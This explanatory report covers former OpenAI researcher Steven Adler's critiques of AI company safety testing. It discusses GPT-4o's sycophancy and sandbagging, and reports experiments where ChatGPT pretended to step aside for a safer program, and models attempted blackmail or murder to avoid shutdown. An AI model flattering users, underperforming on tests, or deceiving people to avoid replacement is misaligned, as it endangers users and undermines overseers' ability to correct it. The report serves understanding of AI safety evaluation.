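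OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors. By May 2026 Musk had lost the lawsuit. The former employees got most of what they had asked for because OpenAI changed its plan, not because of a court ruling. Nobody yet knows whether the foundation would use its power to stop a profitable but dangerous launch.

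### From essays to standards

In 2026 Adler's essays ranged from the possible stages of an AI takeover to how OpenAI investigated a hacking incident involving its AI. He also followed the news closely, and early in the year he dropped a planned lighter article because the US Secretary of War had summoned the head of an AI company to a meeting.

In May 2026 WIRED reported that Adler had co-founded a non-profit, Guidelight AI Standards, with Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI who left in 2019. Guidelight aims to write common safety benchmarks that AI companies can reasonably meet, and to assess the companies' practices in terms that policymakers, investors and journalists can understand. Its first public action was a letter warning investors about the safety record of xAI, Musk's AI company.

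The two founders said working at OpenAI had inspired the project. Hedley had learned there that people inside were worried too and did not have all the answers. Adler said that commercial pressure leads companies to deal with safety problems quickly, which is often appropriate, but that some problems can't be handled "on a just-in-time basis". Guidelight tries to supply some of the outside checking he had called for in 2025, but as a private body it can't force a company to open its records or meet a benchmark.

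### How much can a former insider know?

Adler's experience is most useful for explaining how AI companies work. In a LessWrong comment, for instance, he pointed out that some companies run a few safety tests while a model is still in training, and sometimes run fuller sets on nearly finished versions. Someone who had read only the reports published at launch could easily have missed this earlier testing. Adler didn't think it was enough.

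He also knows many of the people involved. In spring 2025 some OpenAI staff emphasized a new model's success at the company's own programming tasks, and many outsiders dismissed this as hype. Adler said he knew several of these people and didn't think hype was the explanation, though he allowed that it might play a part. His opinion helps in judging whether they were sincere, but it doesn't show that they were right, and he may be generous towards former colleagues.

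OpenAI has released several generations of models since Adler left, and he sometimes warns readers that his knowledge may be out of date. In one comment he wrote that, in his experience, user data had always been less useful than expected, but added that this "might have changed over time". He is also careful about things he didn't see directly. He told The Cognitive Revolution to take his account of the Anthropic split "with a grain of salt", and said he was unsure what motivated OpenAI's leaders.

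Readers will find it harder to allow for confidentiality. Adler stopped twice in that interview to say that a story about GPT-4 was already public, once about the disappointing early model and once about the forecasters OpenAI had consulted. He is evidently careful about what he reveals, so he may know relevant things he can't publish, which could weaken or strengthen his case.

When Adler says that a company's report omits a test it promised, anyone can check by reading the promise and the report. But readers have to rely on his memory and judgement for the claim that colleagues believed in a danger without evidence, unless other people who were there confirm it.

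Adler's interests are also relevant to judging his writing. He earns no subscription fees from the newsletter, but his reputation as a writer depends partly on his years at OpenAI. His bios give him sole credit for testing work that he led with Rosie Campbell. He publicly opposed OpenAI's restructuring while writing about its safety practices. He does disclose in his testing essay that he used to work at OpenAI, and in it he praises the company's commitment as the strongest of any company's.

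Guidelight gives Adler another, newer interest. It writes standards and assesses companies, so it has more to do if people believe those companies can't be trusted to judge themselves, which is also a regular theme of the newsletter. But it needs companies to adopt its benchmarks, which gives Adler a reason not to alienate them. WIRED describes Guidelight's funders only as private donors, so readers can't tell from its report whether any of them has a stake in the companies Guidelight assesses.

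## How did the first issues test what AI companies say about safety?

In the newsletter's early issues, Adler looked at dangerous abilities, flattery and resistance to being shut down in AI models, and at how long companies should test for these problems.

### Did companies test specially trained models?

Task-specific fine-tuning means training a model further on one dangerous task to find out how capable a determined user could make it. For example, a developer might train a finished model on thousands of solved virology problems and then repeat the bioweapons tests. The ordinary version may score lower because it refuses to answer, or because it knows the science but hasn't practiced the task. Adler has also suggested that fine-tuning could reduce "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could.

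Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can train it further in this way. Some developers publish their weights, and others could have theirs stolen. In a September 2025 discussion of the risk with Frazier, Adler pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claimed it could protect its weights from the Chinese government.

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler compared the leading companies' commitments with their public reports. Only OpenAI had promised to test task-specific versions, and there was little evidence that it was doing so. The Financial Times, which covered the complaint in April 2025, pointed to OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, in which the company said that an older model, GPT-4o, could do a certain biological task only after fine-tuning. OpenAI had not published comparable results for its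 newer models, so outsiders could not tell what those models could do after fine-tuning.

OpenAI replied that there was no agreed way to do fine-tuning tests, that its methods were the best it could manage, and that it had described them openly in its reports. This may explain why the tests are hard to do, but OpenAI didn't say whether it had done the ones it promised.

A reader who helped start this kind of testing in 2022 recalled warning colleagues that it would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it. They assured him that fine-tuning would. A weak test can do harm if a company treats a low score as proof that a model is safe.

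Another reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep building better scaffolding for it. Adler largely agreed, but said companies sometimes already have versions specialized for a particular field and don't seem to test those either. He also argued that companies unwilling to do the full test could still make many partial improvements.

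OpenAI did run such a test later in 2025, before publishing the weights of a model called gpt-oss-120b. It trained the model to be dangerous, checked whether it reached the "High" risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework, and concluded that it did not. METR, a non-profit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center, examined the method and made 17 recommendations, as its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) describes. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days.

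This was close to what Adler had asked for, but that doesn't show he caused it. OpenAI had made its promise before he wrote, and it had a strong reason to do this anyway, because it was publishing the weights and anyone could then fine-tune the model.

### Was ChatGPT's flattery fixed?

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had been trying to improve the model's personality but had made it "overly flattering or agreeable", a fault known as sycophancy. Fortune (2025) reported that a sycophantic model may confirm a user's mistaken beliefs about health or money, or abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Adler told the magazine that the behaviour also went against OpenAI's goals for its models.

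OpenAI published a fuller explanation on 2 May, which the software developer Willison (2025) quotes. Several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 9. The honest answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but if training adds the two scores, the flattering answer leads 15 to 12 and the model learns to flatter. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the same general risk, that a model will learn to exploit the quirks of the people who rate it instead of giving better answers.

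Adler wanted to know whether withdrawing the update had solved the problem. He told Frazier that Anthropic had put free sycophancy tests online in 2023 and that OpenAI had not run them. He ran them himself in about an hour, for about 20 cents.

In a simple test of this kind, a tester asks a model the same question many times and changes only the user's stated opinion. The tester might ask 200 times whether a city should build a tram line, with the user in favour half the time and against it the other half. If the model supports the tram in 90 of the 100 conversations where the user is in favour and 30 of the 100 where the user is against, the user's opinion has shifted its answers by 60 percentage points. The tester should also look for shifts in the opposite direction, because a model that contradicted every user would be just as unreliable.

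Adler published his results on 8 May. He called them "extremely weird" and concluded that "we're a long way from making AI behave". The results are for a 2025 model, and a test that costs 20 cents can cover only a small part of how people use ChatGPT.

Later work suggests that no single test would be enough. *syco-bench*, a public set of tests, measures four things:

- whether a model sides with the user in an argument with a friend
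- whether its position follows the user's
- whether it prefers ideas that it is told are the user's own
- whether it plays along with delusions

Models differed substantially on each test, but a model's result on one test was generally a poor predictor of its results on the others. A company could therefore fix one kind of flattery without fixing another. The benchmark also tests each model with and without the standing instructions that its developer adds in the web version, since these can change the results.

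Adler's stronger finding is that OpenAI had skipped an easy test for a known problem. On 2 May, OpenAI acknowledged that its pre-launch checks had not included a specific test for sycophancy, and said that in future it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch. This was a real change of policy, but OpenAI announced it six days before Adler's essay came out.

### Would ChatGPT refuse to be replaced?

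On 11 June Adler published "Would ChatGPT risk your life to avoid getting shut down?" He had given ChatGPT written scenarios in which it was running a system somebody depended on, and a safer program could replace it. ChatGPT could either replace itself or only pretend to. Audacy's *ChatGPT could self preserve even at the risk of it's user* lists some of the settings: monitoring a scuba diver's vital signs, helping a diabetic control blood sugar, flying on autopilot and advising soldiers on strategy.

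In some simulations ChatGPT gave way to the safer program, and in others it pretended to, "even at the cost of the user's safety". Audacy opened its article by saying that ChatGPT could do whatever it needed to preserve itself, which goes well beyond these results. ChatGPT had chosen between courses of action in a fictional scenario, and had not deceived a real diver or kept a real program running.

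Adler also accepted that ChatGPT might choose differently if it believed the danger was real. When he showed it the diving scenario and asked whether it was a test, it said yes roughly 100 percent of the time.

Even that answer is hard to interpret, because the question itself may suggest to the model that it is being tested. A tester would need to ask the same question about ordinary conversations with real customers. If ChatGPT also called 95 percent of those conversations tests, its answer about the diver would be almost no evidence of what it had recognized. If it called only 5 percent of them tests, the answer would be much more informative.

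A model might also choose to pretend for reasons other than a survival instinct. It might be avoiding a change to a diver's equipment halfway through a dive, or continuing the kind of story in which computers disobey. One way to find out is to rewrite the scenario so that the program facing replacement is unrelated software instead of ChatGPT. If ChatGPT pretends just as often, self-preservation isn't the explanation. Swapping the two options would show whether their order affects the choice.

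Anthropic published a larger set of simulations the same month, in which 16 models from several companies played an email agent at a fictional firm. LawAI reports that essentially all of them would attempt blackmail, corporate espionage or murder to avoid being replaced or shut down. Adler's result is therefore unlikely to be specific to ChatGPT, although these models were also responding to scripted scenarios.

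Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) examines how much such a script can contribute. In one experiment, researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, gave it an email saying its replacement would not do so, and told it how it could copy itself to another server. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had concluded that AI systems "want to survive like we do".

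Asked to defend this, Hinton argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will see that it needs to survive to achieve its main goal. On that view, having a goal that shutdown would frustrate is enough to make a model try to survive, even without an instinct to do so. A diver would face the same danger, but the remedy might lie in the goals and instructions people give the model.

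Adler told Frazier that readers of this research are "always squinting a little bit" to judge how closely it matches the real world. He thinks this problem is solvable and wants more groups to build realistic experiments.

### Would a minimum testing period stop the rush?

Careful tests take time, and Adler said in September 2025 that companies increasingly wanted to launch a model within days of having it ready. His proposed minimum testing period would apply to the most advanced models, known as frontier models, from every leading developer, so that none could get ahead by testing less. He later talked to Frazier about a norm of waiting "at least a few weeks".

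In the earlier example of two labs, a lab that rushed while its rival tested got 4 points instead of 3 because it launched first. Suppose full testing takes five weeks, a hurried check takes one, and a rule makes both labs wait six. The hurried lab no longer launches sooner, but it still saves the cost of four weeks of testing. If that saving is worth 0.2 points, the hurried lab gets 3.2 points and a careful lab gets 3. The rule has cut the reward for rushing from 1 point to 0.2, and a modest penalty for skipping tests could remove the rest.

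The labs would still race to finish training, though. Whoever finished a month earlier could still launch a month earlier.

The example also shows why the time spent on testing is a poor measure of its quality. OpenAI could have spent six weeks testing GPT-4o and still not run the one-hour test for flattery. Adler makes a similar point by comparing AI tests to American crash tests, which drive a car into a wall at 35 miles per hour. An AI company that would rather not know the result can choose an easier test, equivalent to a crash at 10 miles per hour.

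Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that the testing period was "far from a panacea". He would like minimum standards for staff, computing power, the dangers that companies test for and the methods they use. Those standards would do more for safety than a testing period, but they are harder to write and enforce because an inspector can check how long a company tested much more easily than judge the quality of a bioweapons test.

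Adler mentions one alternative, letting companies decide how to test and relying on the threat of liability, as SB 1047 would have done.

A rule about public launches would also leave companies free to use a new model internally. Adler regards this as a serious gap, because the most dangerous moment may come when a company's own engineers first use the model. They might ask it to edit the security code that keeps it confined to the company's computers. If the rule delays the launch but not this use, the company may rely on an untested model internally for longer. A testing period could cover internal use too, but only if it started before the engineers began using the model.

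American rules don't bind foreign developers, so Adler again relies on a verifiable international agreement. He cites the US-China understanding that AI should stay out of nuclear command and control. That was easy to accept because neither country had much to gain by breaking it. Governments might accept a few weeks' delay more readily than giving up AGI, since it is a much smaller sacrifice. They would still need a way to tell when a foreign company had finished training a model.

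Neither of the main laws now in force sets a minimum number of days for testing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report on their risk assessments.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that outside safety testing before a launch still depended on companies choosing to give testers access. One person told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies, and blamed this for short testing windows and limited access.

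Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since proposed regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's plan is much more detailed about overriding state laws than about how to measure danger, where to set the thresholds or who would assess it. Anthropic proposes government testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Many people had already called for compulsory testing, so the proposals don't show that Adler persuaded either company.

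### What proof did Adler want about erotica and mental health?

On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" associated with ChatGPT and would relax its restrictions. Verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica from December. Adler responded two weeks later with an essay in The New York Times, asking OpenAI to prove that the problems were under control.

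Adler had dealt with erotic uses of OpenAI's models before. In spring 2021, when he led product safety, his team found that a customer's text adventure game was full of sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abduction. Players often started these stories, but sometimes the AI led players into them. One analysis classed more than 30 percent of players' conversations as "explicitly lewd". After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models.

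Adler worried about giving erotica to users who had formed intense emotional attachments to chatbots, particularly those with mental health problems, though he did not argue that adults should never have access to it. He didn't think OpenAI's word was enough, and wanted the company to publish its mental health figures regularly, perhaps every quarter, as other technology companies do with some of their safety data.

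OpenAI had released some figures on 27 October, the day before the essay appeared. It estimated that in a given week about 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

Adler welcomed the release but objected that it gave no earlier figures for comparison. The problem would have halved by October if the second rate had been 0.30 percent in July, but grown by half if it had been 0.10 percent.

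OpenAI also reported that an updated model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations. This suggests that the model's replies improved by OpenAI's own standards, but not that fewer users were in distress. The company promised to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. Adler had wanted commitments like this, but OpenAI made this one before his essay came out.

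December passed without the launch of erotica. OpenAI said it first wanted to get better at estimating users' ages.
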